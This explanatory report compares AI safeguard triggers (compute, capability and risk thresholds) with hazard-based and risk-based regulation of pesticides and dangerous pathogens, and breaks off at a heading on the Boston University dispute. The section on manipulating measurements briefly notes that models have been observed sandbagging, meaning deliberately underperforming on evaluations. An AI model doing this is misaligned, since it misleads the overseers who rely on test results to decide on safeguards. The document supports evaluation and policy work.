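# Risk Thresholds and Capability Thresholds as Triggers for AI Safeguards

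## What a safeguard trigger is and what it can measure

AI safety rules often require a developer to take certain measures only once a model reaches a stated level of danger or ability. The developer must then filter dangerous requests, restrict who can use the model, guard it against theft or delay its release. These measures are safeguards, and the condition that makes them obligatory is the trigger. The two main kinds of trigger in the debate are a limit on risk, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm, and a capability the model has shown, such as breaking into a computer network unaided.

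Most existing triggers are in safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish on how they assess severe risks and when they add safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most of these frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, but they define their thresholds differently and attach different actions to them. They typically put no explicit number on the risk a company will accept, whereas aviation and nuclear power do.

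### Why the condition comes first

The rule usually takes the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place." Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which X is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The coaching counts if it gives them a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. Y requires that a determined user reliably fail to get such advice from the released model, and that a terrorist group be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, its numerical parameters, because anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy or even store the model. Company frameworks generally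 have this structure, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes them as nested if-then commitments, with thresholds defined within each domain of risk.

There are three reasons to define a safeguard trigger before any model can meet it. The plainest is that a company with a finished model has strong financial incentives to find its risk acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that a limit chosen beforehand leaves less room for that kind of reasoning. The second is that safeguards take time to build. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that defences against weapons and cyber risks may need significant resources and lead time, and that decisions tend to become ad hoc without a predefined threshold. The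 third is political, since people who expect a dangerous capability next year and people who never expect it can agree to the same conditional rule, because the second group expects to pay for little beyond the testing.

The drawback of writing the rule early is that it has to cover models nobody has seen. The Carnegie paper concedes that many of today's tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. A company bound by a fixed limit also can't argue about how much risk is too much, so it may be tempted to understate how much risk there is. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main objections to risk limits.

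### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is a thing's capacity to cause harm, regardless of how likely that harm is. Concentrated acid is as corrosive in a locked cabinet as on a kitchen table, but the two cases differ in exposure, meaning who or what the hazard can reach. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so it depends on the hazard, the exposure and any precautions in place. For a model that people might misuse, exposure includes how many malicious people can access it, how skilled they are, and how well prepared their targets are.

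Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put this into a formula. For a single route to harm, such as ransomware attacks on small firms, the expected harm in a year is

E = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. A model can raise any of the three. It can bring in people who would not otherwise have tried, make each attempt more likely to work, or make a successful attack more damaging. To find what AI adds, one calculates E with the model and without it, takes the difference, and sums over all the routes.

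Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds, given the other models and tools already available. Measuring marginal risk is appealing because it seems odd to blame a new model for harm that people could do just as well with an old one, but the result depends on the baseline, which might be a world without AI, today's models, or the models that competitors will probably release next month. Koessler and colleagues warn that using competitors' expected models as the baseline could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. They also insist on absolute figures for the increase, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that if developers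 compare each new model only with earlier AI systems, growing potential for harm can come to look like acceptable progress. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about open releases, where a series of individually acceptable increases can compound into a large increase in total risk.

### Compute, capability and risk as measures

A safeguard trigger can measure three main things, which get harder to measure the closer they are to harm.

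A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know this number and can forecast it before training begins. Training computation is only a loose proxy for danger. Models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, but neither relationship always holds. The Frontier Model Forum observes that better algorithms may allow high-risk systems to be built with less computation than experts once believed, so a limit can miss small dangerous models while making evaluators examine many large harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues add that developers now improve models by using more computation when the model answers, which a count of training operations does not include. For reasons like these, Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny,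 much as some statutes already do.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which further safeguards become necessary. To check whether a model has reached it, testers use evaluations that range from multiple-choice questions on virology to simulated break-ins on a practice network. Capability is a proxy for harm, because a model that cannot help with an attack adds little to the danger of one. But these evaluations don't measure how many people want to carry out the attack, whether they can get hold of the model, or how ready society is to stop them.

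A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated risk itself. Other industries have used such limits for decades, and Koessler and colleagues collect several. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A limit can also be disproportionately strict for accidents that kill many people. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, the maximum yearly probability of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths, from 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths to 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths.

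This form of limit can apply to AI, but it is hard to produce a risk estimate to compare with it. Aviation experts have long records of failures and understand how aircraft fail. For advanced AI, there is little incident data, the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened, and nobody understands well why the systems go wrong. Estimates therefore rely on modelling and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but they call the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of using risk limits.

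### One model under two access rules

The same model can pose very different risks depending on who has access to it. To use invented numbers, suppose a model lets a moderately skilled attacker break into a small company's network in one attempt out of fifty, and each break-in costs the victim $1 million. If the developer offers the model to anyone with a credit card, attackers make 10,000 attempts a year with it, and the expected annual harm is 10,000 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $200 million. If the developer offers it only to a few hundred vetted security professionals, there might be ten malicious attempts a year, through a stolen account or a rogue employee, and the expected annual harm falls to $200,000. A capability test would give the same result in both cases, because the success rate is still one in fifty, even though the risk differs by a factor of a thousand.

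Developers already release models this way. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI similarly gave unrestricted use of its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

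Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, increases exposure. Anterola and colleagues represent access by a multiplier on expected harm, set at 1 for a model open to the public through an online service. The multiplier is below 1 for vetted access. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safety layers and build it into automated tools, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. On their illustrative figures, the same model could be unacceptable with open weights or public access yet potentially acceptable under strong enough vetting. Whether any real vetting scheme is strong enough is an empirical question that their calculation does not settle.

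A capability threshold can still be useful, because a rule can state the capability in its "if" clause and deal with access in its "then" clause, roughly as the weapons example does. But whoever writes the rule has to guess at the exposure when choosing the threshold, and the guess may be wrong by the time a model crosses it.

### The two errors

A trigger can fire when there is little danger or fail to fire when there is much. The first error costs money, causes delay, and keeps useful tools from people who would have done no harm with them. The second leaves people exposed to the danger the rule was meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

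Capability triggers can produce false alarms and miss real dangers. A model may pass a test because it memorised similar problems during training, and then fail at anything unfamiliar. Or the ability may be real but the danger small, because the people who would abuse it have no access or because defences have improved. Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that companies were setting thresholds by asking whether a capability could possibly cause large-scale harm, with little attention to how likely that was, and that this could make the thresholds too strict. A model can also look harmless because the testers did not try hard enough. With different prompts, extra training or better tools, the same model may do what it failed to do in the test. The reliability of a capability result therefore depends on the quality of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance.

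Moving the threshold reduces either false alarms or misses but increases the other, and only better measurement reduces both. A common approach is to add a buffer, so that safeguards begin when tests suggest the dangerous ability is near, before anyone has clearly shown it. Buffers suit the tests that developers mostly run, which are deliberately easier than the dangerous task. A model that cannot answer biology exam questions would probably be a poor adviser on bioweapons, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it would be a capable one. Easy tests can therefore rule danger out more readily than they can confirm it. In 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models because they could not rule it out, accepting a possible false alarm to avoid a possible miss. Koessler and colleagues suggest a wider margin of safety the more consequential and irreversible the harm,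 which seems right but leaves open how much delay and expense a given margin is worth.

### Four questions to ask of a trigger

Triggers as different as a count of operations and an estimate of deaths can be compared by asking whether anyone can measure the quantity, whether an interested party can manipulate it, whether its meaning is clear, and whether an outsider can check the result.

A measurement can trigger a safeguard reliably only if it shows which side of the threshold a model is on, and this can be hard to tell even with a concrete test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two attempts out of ten. Anterola and colleagues point out that this result is statistically compatible with a true success rate from about 3 to 56 percent. An early report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview gave three completions out of ten, and a later evaluation gave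 six. Success also rises with the amount of text a model may generate during the test. A model that scores zero under one text limit may finish the attack under a higher one, so a threshold is incomplete unless it includes the limit.

Manipulation means changing the measurement without changing the danger. A developer can get a low capability score without falsifying anything by testing briefly, on a small budget, with mediocre tools. The model may also distort the score, since researchers have observed models in experiments performing below their real ability on evaluations, which is called sandbagging. Risk estimates leave even more room for manipulation because they rest on many uncertain judgements. A company can settle each of these in its own favour and still produce a figure that looks plausible.

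A trigger is clear if two competent readers, given the same evidence, would agree on whether a model has met it. The cyber thresholds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 show how readers might disagree. OpenAI's "High" level depended on what a model can do, for example automating a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's threshold depended on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with the model's help, and required "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues conclude that one capability could meet OpenAI's condition without yet meeting Google DeepMind's. It also matters who is using the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises company thresholds for often not specifying whether the model must be dangerous in the hands of a novice or of an expert, who might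 get much more out of it.

Outside checking depends on who holds the evidence. Companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests that nobody else can repeat. A standard practice network would let a third party verify at least the capability. Claims about access are harder to verify, because the auditor would need the company's records of how often its identity checks admit the wrong person and how often users evade its monitoring. A full risk estimate needs evidence from both developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious groups and on weak points in national defences. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of safety frameworks and no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk was acceptable.

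## Pesticides and chemicals: regulating by hazard or by risk

Pesticide regulators had to choose between hazard and risk as a trigger for restrictions decades before AI developers did. The European Union refuses to approve some substances because of the harm they can cause, much as a capability threshold restricts a model because of what it can do. US regulators mostly estimate how much harm a pesticide will do in actual use and weigh that against its benefits.

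### The EU's hazard cut-offs

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) governs which active substances, the ingredients that kill the weed or pest, may go into pesticides. Its second annex lists properties that disqualify a substance. Regulators call these properties cut-offs because a substance with any of them normally fails before anyone estimates people's exposure to it.

| Property | What disqualifies the substance | Exception for negligible exposure | Emergency exception |
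|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenic | Category 1A or 1B | Yes | Only for 1B with a safe dose |
| Toxic to reproduction | Category 1A or 1B | Yes | Only for 1B |
| Endocrine disrupting | Hormonal effects that may harm people or wildlife | Yes | Yes |
| Mutagenic | Category 1A or 1B | No | No |
| Persistent | Lasting pollution, usually with build-up in living things | No | No |

The categories come from the EU's general system for classifying chemicals. Category 1A means that human evidence shows the effect, and category 1B means that regulators presume it, largely from animal studies. If they only suspect the effect, the substance goes into category 2 and the cut-off does not apply. The persistence rules use numerical thresholds. For example, a substance is "very persistent and very bioaccumulative" if its half-life is more than 60 days in water or 180 days in soil or sediment, and it builds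 up in aquatic animals to more than 5,000 times its concentration in the water.

The exception for negligible exposure is narrow. The legal test, quoted in the European Commission's (2015) technical guidance on the human-health cut-offs, requires closed systems or other conditions that exclude human contact. Residues in food must also stay below a very low default limit. The regulation does not define negligible exposure for wildlife, but the campaign group PAN Europe argues that it should also mean no contact. The emergency exception allows approval for up to five years when a serious danger to crops has no other remedy. According to PAN Europe, nobody has used this exception, because no one has proved that a disqualified substance was essential.

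In the EU, a substance that clears the hazard cut-offs still goes through a risk assessment, which compares the doses that farm workers, consumers and wildlife would receive with doses that regulators consider safe. Approvals also expire, which forces regulators to review the evidence again. A pending reform would relax this requirement. Moreau (2026), in *«La parole des scientifiques est bafouée»*, reports that member states agreed in September 2026 on a version that would prolong many approvals by several years. The European Parliament has postponed its vote on unlimited approvals until 2027. Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026) adds that 52 learned societies and medical organisations had just called for an independent evaluation of the health risks.

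### Exposure and benefits in US law

Under the main American pesticide statute, the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asks whether a pesticide poses an unreasonable risk to people or the environment, taking into account the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using it. A carcinogen can pass this test if people take in little of it or if farmers would lose a great deal without it.

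For a carcinogen, the basic calculation is

R = D × q

where R is the added chance of cancer over a lifetime, D the average daily dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and q the potency, meaning the added lifetime chance per unit of daily dose. To use invented numbers, a residue with a potency of 0.01 that people eat at 0.00005 milligrams per kilogram a day adds a risk of one in two million. In the early 1990s, according to Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, in *Pesticides* (1994)), EPA generally called an added risk negligible at one in a million or lower, using deliberately cautious methods. The invented residue would pass. If people ate three times as much of it, it would fail, although the chemical would be exactly as carcinogenic as before.

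Both D and q are uncertain. EPA usually estimates q by extrapolating from animals given high doses to people exposed to much lower ones, and estimating D requires knowing what people eat and how farmers spray. A hazard cut-off avoids most of this estimation.

### The Delaney Clause

The United States also had a hazard trigger, which was stricter than the EU's. In 1958 Congress added the Delaney Clause to food law, forbidding regulators to treat a food additive as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals at any dose. According to GAO's report, a pesticide residue counted as an additive if it became more concentrated in a ready-to-eat processed food than the law allowed on the raw crop, or if it came from pesticide applied during or after processing. A carcinogenic pesticide could therefore be legal on fresh tomatoes but illegal in tomato paste.

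As science improved, the ban widened even though its wording did not change. In the 1950s chemists could usually detect residues at around parts per million, and by the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion. Foods that had once tested clean now contained measurable carcinogens, which might have been there all along. Toxicologists were also finding cancers in animals dosed with pesticides already on the market. *The Current System*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies study, attributes the trouble to this new information, EPA's practices and the interaction of two statutes.

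Congress later amended the clause to allow carcinogenic additives in animal feed as long as an approved method found no residue in the resulting food. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods* that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could prohibit such an additive if no method could reliably measure residues at the "no residue" level. Even a limit of zero therefore required someone to judge what level counted as "no residue".

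EPA tried to soften the rule for pesticides. It had permitted residues of benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin in processed foods before anyone had evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 it found that all four did, but it kept the permissions because it considered the risk negligible. A federal appeals court rejected this in July 1992, holding that the clause had no exception for negligible risks (summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly*, 1992). The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 1993.

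The ruling could also affect raw crops, because EPA's policy was to refuse a pesticide on a raw crop whenever the clause barred it from the processed version. EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides were carcinogenic at some level and might face a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. It was less clear how much a ban would affect growers. A California official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that growers used benomyl on about 40 crops that go into processed food. A Farm Bureau spokesman said that the four chemicals were not widely used for processed foods in the state and that farmers could probably find alternatives.

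Disputes continued under a flat ban too. A petition challenged the policy on raw crops as illegal and unsound, along with the way EPA decided whether a processed food needed its own limit. EPA also had to seek public comment on which pesticide uses the ruling affected.

Congress replaced the rule for pesticide residues in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. Raw and processed foods now come under one standard, a "reasonable certainty" that no harm will result from a person's combined exposure through food and other sources. This standard is looser than the Delaney clause but stricter than FIFRA's old weighing of risks against benefits, because it leaves much less room for benefits to excuse a dietary risk. The Delaney clause still applies to additives that are not pesticide residues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*. In January 2025 the FDA used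 it to revoke permission for the dye Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said that the mechanism behind those cancers does not occur in humans.

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, shows how hard it can be to determine whether a substance is a hazard, even when it is a single, heavily studied molecule. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer under some conditions, but does not estimate how many cancers it causes at the doses people receive. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans, and EPA's pesticide office has described it as "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans".

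The common explanation that IARC judged hazard while the regulators judged risk is only partly right, because EFSA's conclusion is also about hazard. EFSA had to assess hazard because a category 1B classification would have triggered the EU cut-off. The bodies also used different evidence. IARC relied on publicly available studies and considered commercial mixtures as well as pure glyphosate. EFSA concentrated on the active substance, and both regulators drew on manufacturers' unpublished studies. Outsiders could check IARC's evidence more easily, but IARC had fewer studies to work from.

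In November 2026, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three reviews of studies on glyphosate and cancer. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) presents them as a rebuke to EPA. The campaign group stresses strong evidence in animals and an association with blood cancers in people, and attributes the disagreement with EPA mainly to the agencies' different rules for judging studies. The blogger Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, reads the same reviews as close to a null result. The two human studies that the reviewers rated highest found no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the main cancer at issue. In the largest recent rodent study, cancers appeared mostly at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, a hundred times the daily intake that EU regulators consider acceptable.

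The reviews are more tentative than the campaign group's headline. According to them, glyphosate may be a human carcinogen, but the effects were "generally of small magnitude and not uniformly replicated across studies". A risk assessor can include that uncertainty when estimating the risk at ordinary doses, whereas a regulator applying a hazard cut-off has to decide whether or not glyphosate counts as a carcinogen.

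In the United States, a federal court threw out EPA's cancer finding on glyphosate in 2022, partly because the agency had departed from its own guidelines. EPA expects to finish a new risk assessment early in 2027. The health department will help with research, but EPA keeps sole authority over the decision (Neeley, 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*). In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that FIFRA overrides a Missouri man's claim that Monsanto failed to warn him about cancer. The majority reasoned that his claim would require a different label from the one EPA required, while the dissent saw no conflict between a cancer warning and the statute (NPR, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*). Other kinds of claim over Roundup and cancer can continue (Maurin, 2026, *Trotz Sieg vor höchstem US-Gericht*). The ruling makes EPA's conclusion matter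 more, since juries can no longer use IARC's classification to require a warning that EPA does not.

The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years in 2023. A legal challenge to the renewal was still awaiting judgment at the end of October 2026, six months after the hearing, according to *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026) by Agir pour l'Environnement, one of the groups that brought the challenge. The German foundation Aurelia Stiftung has already won a case about the year before the renewal, when the European Commission extended the old approval without a finished risk assessment. According to the foundation's *Glyphosat* (2026), the court held in November 2025 that such extensions cannot be automatic, and that the Commission must check whether manufacturers caused the delay by sending data late or incomplete. The foundation sued again in September 2026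 because the Commission treats the matter as closed. If a product stays on sale during its review, the manufacturer can benefit from delays without falsifying any results.

### The argument over hazard triggers

Supporters of hazard triggers point out that regulators need little information to apply them, because they don't have to estimate exposure. Exposure depends on the crop, the weather, the sprayer and whether workers wear gloves, and a manufacturer can make a substance look safe by assuming that everyone follows the label. A hazard rule doesn't rely on those assumptions. Companies also learn early which ingredients not to develop. Lists of dangerous pathogens are similarly simple for laboratories to use.

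Hazard-based regulation can deliver its promised speed only if regulators have a workable definition of the hazard. The EU barred endocrine disruptors in 2009 but did not adopt full scientific criteria for identifying them until 2018, and regulators used stopgap criteria in the meantime. The glyphosate dispute suggests a further limit, which is that when the decision depends on a classification, the parties fight over the classification as hard as they would otherwise fight over exposure.

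Opponents object to bans on exposures that do no harm, such as Delaney's ban on residues that added less than a one-in-a-million risk. They also worry that banned products could be replaced by more harmful ones. William Reilly, who headed EPA when the court ruled, warned that this could happen with low-risk pesticides. Delaney made it more likely because the clause considered only cancer, so a replacement could poison farm workers or damage the nervous system and still comply. The same thing can happen when the replacement is less studied. Some manufacturers replaced bisphenol A, a plastics chemical with hormonal effects, with the closely related bisphenol S, which later research found also had hormonal effects.

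Ragnar Löfstedt, a risk researcher at King's College London, set off a debate with a 2011 article on whether Europe should regulate chemicals by hazard or by risk. *Comment on Risk versus Hazard* (2017), a reply, credits him with showing how the hazard-based approach determined what happened to two important chemicals on the EU market, and describes his account of how national attitudes, technical knowledge and economic interests shape the outcome. If these factors do shape it, a hazard rule leaves more room for politics than its supporters hope, because governments still choose which hazards to pursue and how to interpret the evidence.

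Another reply under the same title, *Comment on Risk versus Hazard* (2017), argues that treating hazard and risk as two separate methods of assessment is confusing. This criticism seems fair, since every risk assessment begins by identifying hazards, and the EU's pesticide regulation uses both in sequence. The practical disagreement is over how much a regulator should do based on hazard identification alone, and who must supply the missing evidence about exposure.

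Evidence on whether hazard-based or risk-based regulation protects people better is thin. A longer list of banned pesticides does not show that fewer people fell ill. European and American farmers also differ in their crops, climate and other regulations, so a difference in health between the two populations would be weak evidence about the effect of the trigger. The closest thing to a direct comparison is a 1987 National Academies study, which modelled ways of applying the Delaney Clause and compared them with a negligible-risk limit. It concluded that such a limit, applied consistently to all pesticides and all foods, could sharply reduce exposure to carcinogens with only a modest loss of benefits. The result depended on EPA's potency and exposure estimates, but it counts against the assumption that a zero limit must protect people more. Zero tolerance applied to processed food, while much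 looser rules for raw food still allowed people to be exposed to the same chemicals.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A model's capability resembles a hazard in that it does not depend on who has access. Regulating by capability also faces some of the same objections as regulating by hazard. Koessler and colleagues criticize company thresholds for paying little attention to likelihood, much as EPA criticized Delaney. A ban on one model may also send its users to another with weaker safeguards, as a ban on one pesticide may send farmers to a worse one. Restricting a model to vetted users resembles the EU's exception for closed systems, although vetting is far easier to breach, for instance with a stolen password, than a sealed greenhouse.

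The comparison with AI weakens because a molecule stays the same. Glyphosate is chemically identical to what it was in 2015, and only people's knowledge of it has changed. An AI model can become more capable after its evaluation, when its developer trains it further, connects it to new tools or lets it work longer on each task. If the weights are public, anyone can make these changes. Pesticide regulators face a milder version of this problem, because the other ingredients in a weedkiller can make the mixture more toxic than the active substance alone, which is why EPA's new research programme covers these mixtures. AI evaluators have more reason to test the finished product, with its tools attached, and to treat the result as valid only for that configuration.

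Under the Delaney Clause, more sensitive chemistry revealed traces that were no more dangerous than they had been before they could be detected. More skilful elicitation of AI models, by contrast, reveals abilities that an attacker might draw out by the same methods. If more models cross an AI threshold as testing improves, the tests may be detecting real dangers that earlier tests missed. They may also be detecting abilities that only a laboratory with a large budget could bring out.

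Exposure is also less stable for AI. Farmers' use of a weedkiller changes over seasons, and regulators can track the change by measuring residues in food. A leak of model weights can make a restricted system available to anyone within a day, and malicious users, unlike people who eat pesticide residues, seek out the hazard. This strengthens the case for a hazard trigger, since an exposure estimate may be useless by the time someone acts on it. But a hazard trigger for AI requires much more frequent testing than one for chemicals. The EU can approve a pesticide for ten or fifteen years at a time, whereas a capability result may need replacing after the next round of training or the next new tool.

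## Dangerous pathogens: lists, risk groups and definitions of enhanced viruses

Viruses and bacteria mutate, and scientists sometimes alter them on purpose, so rules for dangerous pathogens have to cover organisms that do not exist yet, much as AI rules have to cover models that nobody has trained. Regulators have used lists of named organisms, risk groups that grade organisms from 1 to 4, and definitions based on properties, which cover any organism that laboratory work makes sufficiently contagious and deadly.

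### The Select Agent list

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* has about sixty entries, including anthrax, Ebola, smallpox, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease. Anyone who wants to work with one of them must register with the federal government, regardless of who funds the research. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) also requires laboratories to have a responsible official, access controls, security and biosafety plans, staff training, an incident plan, and records. Regulators require extra security for the entries they consider most dangerous, called Tier 1.

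A list is fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector mainly has to establish which pathogens a laboratory has. Some entries still need interpretation. For example, the list excludes the milder of the two main types of mpox virus, but only if the laboratory can verify which type it has. Newcastle disease virus, which infects poultry, is covered only if it scores at least 0.7 on a standard test of virulence or has a protein sequence typical of virulent strains. Failing to find that sequence does not prove that the virus is harmless.

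The list changes slowly. Regulators are supposed to review it every two years, but a review with a 2020 docket number did not produce a proposal until January 2024, in CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). The resulting changes took effect in January 2025. They removed five agents, including three *Brucella* species, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*.

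Two entries on the list cover altered viruses: the reconstructed 1918 pandemic flu virus, and any hybrid made by deliberately giving SARS-CoV-2, the Covid virus, genes that make the original SARS virus of 2003 dangerous. Regulators could add each entry only after someone had made the virus or at least thought of it. SARS-CoV-2 itself is not on the list, so a hybrid of two Covid variants isn't covered either.

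### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Risk groups classify organisms by the harm they do to people. Group 1 organisms do not normally make healthy adults ill. Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and usually treatable. Group 3 organisms, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, can cause serious or fatal disease, though treatments may exist. Group 4 organisms, such as Ebola virus, cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually cannot prevent or cure.

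Biosafety levels also run from 1 to 4, but they grade a laboratory's containment. Level 1 is an ordinary teaching laboratory with basic hygiene, and at level 4 people work in air-supplied suits or through sealed glove ports. Anthropic named its AI safety levels after biosafety levels. There are also proposals for AI hazard levels.

An organism's risk group does not by itself determine the biosafety level it needs, because the actual risk also depends on what people do with the organism and how competent they are. But both scales have four steps, so it is easy to match them by number and put every group 3 organism in a level 3 laboratory. The World Health Organization (WHO) tried to end this habit in its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), which says that describing both scales in earlier manuals led to the "misconception" that one directly determines the other.

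The manual therefore starts from the planned work. Staff gather information about the organism, procedures, equipment, building and people involved. They then estimate how likely an exposure or release is and how bad it would be, and combine the two in a matrix. A severe outcome counts as a medium risk if it is unlikely and a very high risk if it is likely. If the result exceeds the risk the organisation has decided to accept, staff add precautions and estimate the residual risk again. The manual groups precautions into core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment measures. Most clinical and diagnostic work needs only the core requirements.

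WHO had practical reasons for the change. A review of recent laboratory infections found that human factors, rather than failures of engineered controls, caused most of them, so an expensive facility does little good if staff have not learned to use it. Matching the containment level to the risk group number can also make a poor country pay for a high-containment facility to do fairly safe diagnostic work. Conversely, a laboratory that grows large volumes of a group 2 organism may need more than level 2 precautions. The risk from an escaped pathogen also depends on location, because more people have some immunity where the disease is already common.

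Assessing each piece of work also has drawbacks. Two laboratories can assess the same organism differently, and WHO expects results to vary considerably between institutions and countries. Beyond what national law requires, each organisation sets its own level of acceptable risk, so it can change the result of an assessment without changing the work. The manual warns organisations not to raise that level unnecessarily instead of paying for precautions. An outside inspector would find it much harder to enforce that warning than to check whether a group 3 organism was in a level 3 laboratory.

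Risk groups still determine who must approve a project. Under the current rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a local biosafety committee needs NIH's permission to lower containment for any project. A draft policy from August 2026 would require NIH approval only for the first such request involving a group 3 or 4 organism and leave group 2 to the committee (NIH, 2026). Under the draft, a single committee member could approve work with natural group 2 organisms or genetically modified group 1 organisms. But a modified organism may no longer fit its original risk group. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), which closed in October, NIH asked whether risk groups remain a useful baseline in such cases, compared with biosafety levels.

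### From bird flu to a general definition

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed people who caught it from poultry, but it did not spread readily from person to person. Supporters said such work would help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in natural viruses. Critics feared the new virus might escape or someone might copy it.

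Dangerous strains of bird flu were already select agents. The listing controlled who could hold the virus and how they secured it, but it did not settle whether the government should pay scientists to make it more contagious.

The first new rules were narrow. A 2012 policy on "dual use research of concern", research that people could misapply to cause serious harm, covered seven kinds of experiment on fifteen named agents. In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, added a review for proposals that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. In autumn 2014 the government went further and paused funding for research "anticipated to enhance" how easily influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread or how ill they make people, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Such work is often called gain-of-function research, but the term covers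 much harmless biology too, because it can mean giving any organism a new or stronger trait. In 2016 a federal advisory board proposed the phrase "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small part that could produce a pandemic virus.

The rule that followed the pause, Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), named no organisms. Its text is in HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). A potential pandemic pathogen must be both "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent". It counts as enhanced if it results from "the enhancement of the transmissibility and/or virulence of a pathogen". Natural strains do not count as enhanced, however dangerous they are, and neither do strains that scientists modify while developing vaccines or monitoring outbreaks.

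Research that met this definition could still be funded, but the funding agency first had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen to a review panel in the department. The panel considered, among other things, whether the pathogen could credibly cause a pandemic, whether a safer method would answer the same question, and whether the benefits justified the risks. It could advise rejecting the proposal or funding it with extra precautions. P3CO thus used a property of the virus to trigger a risk assessment.

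Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that by October 2022 the panel had reviewed only three studies that NIH proposed to fund. This might be because few scientists proposed dangerous work, or because agencies referred too little of it to the panel.

### The Boston University dispute

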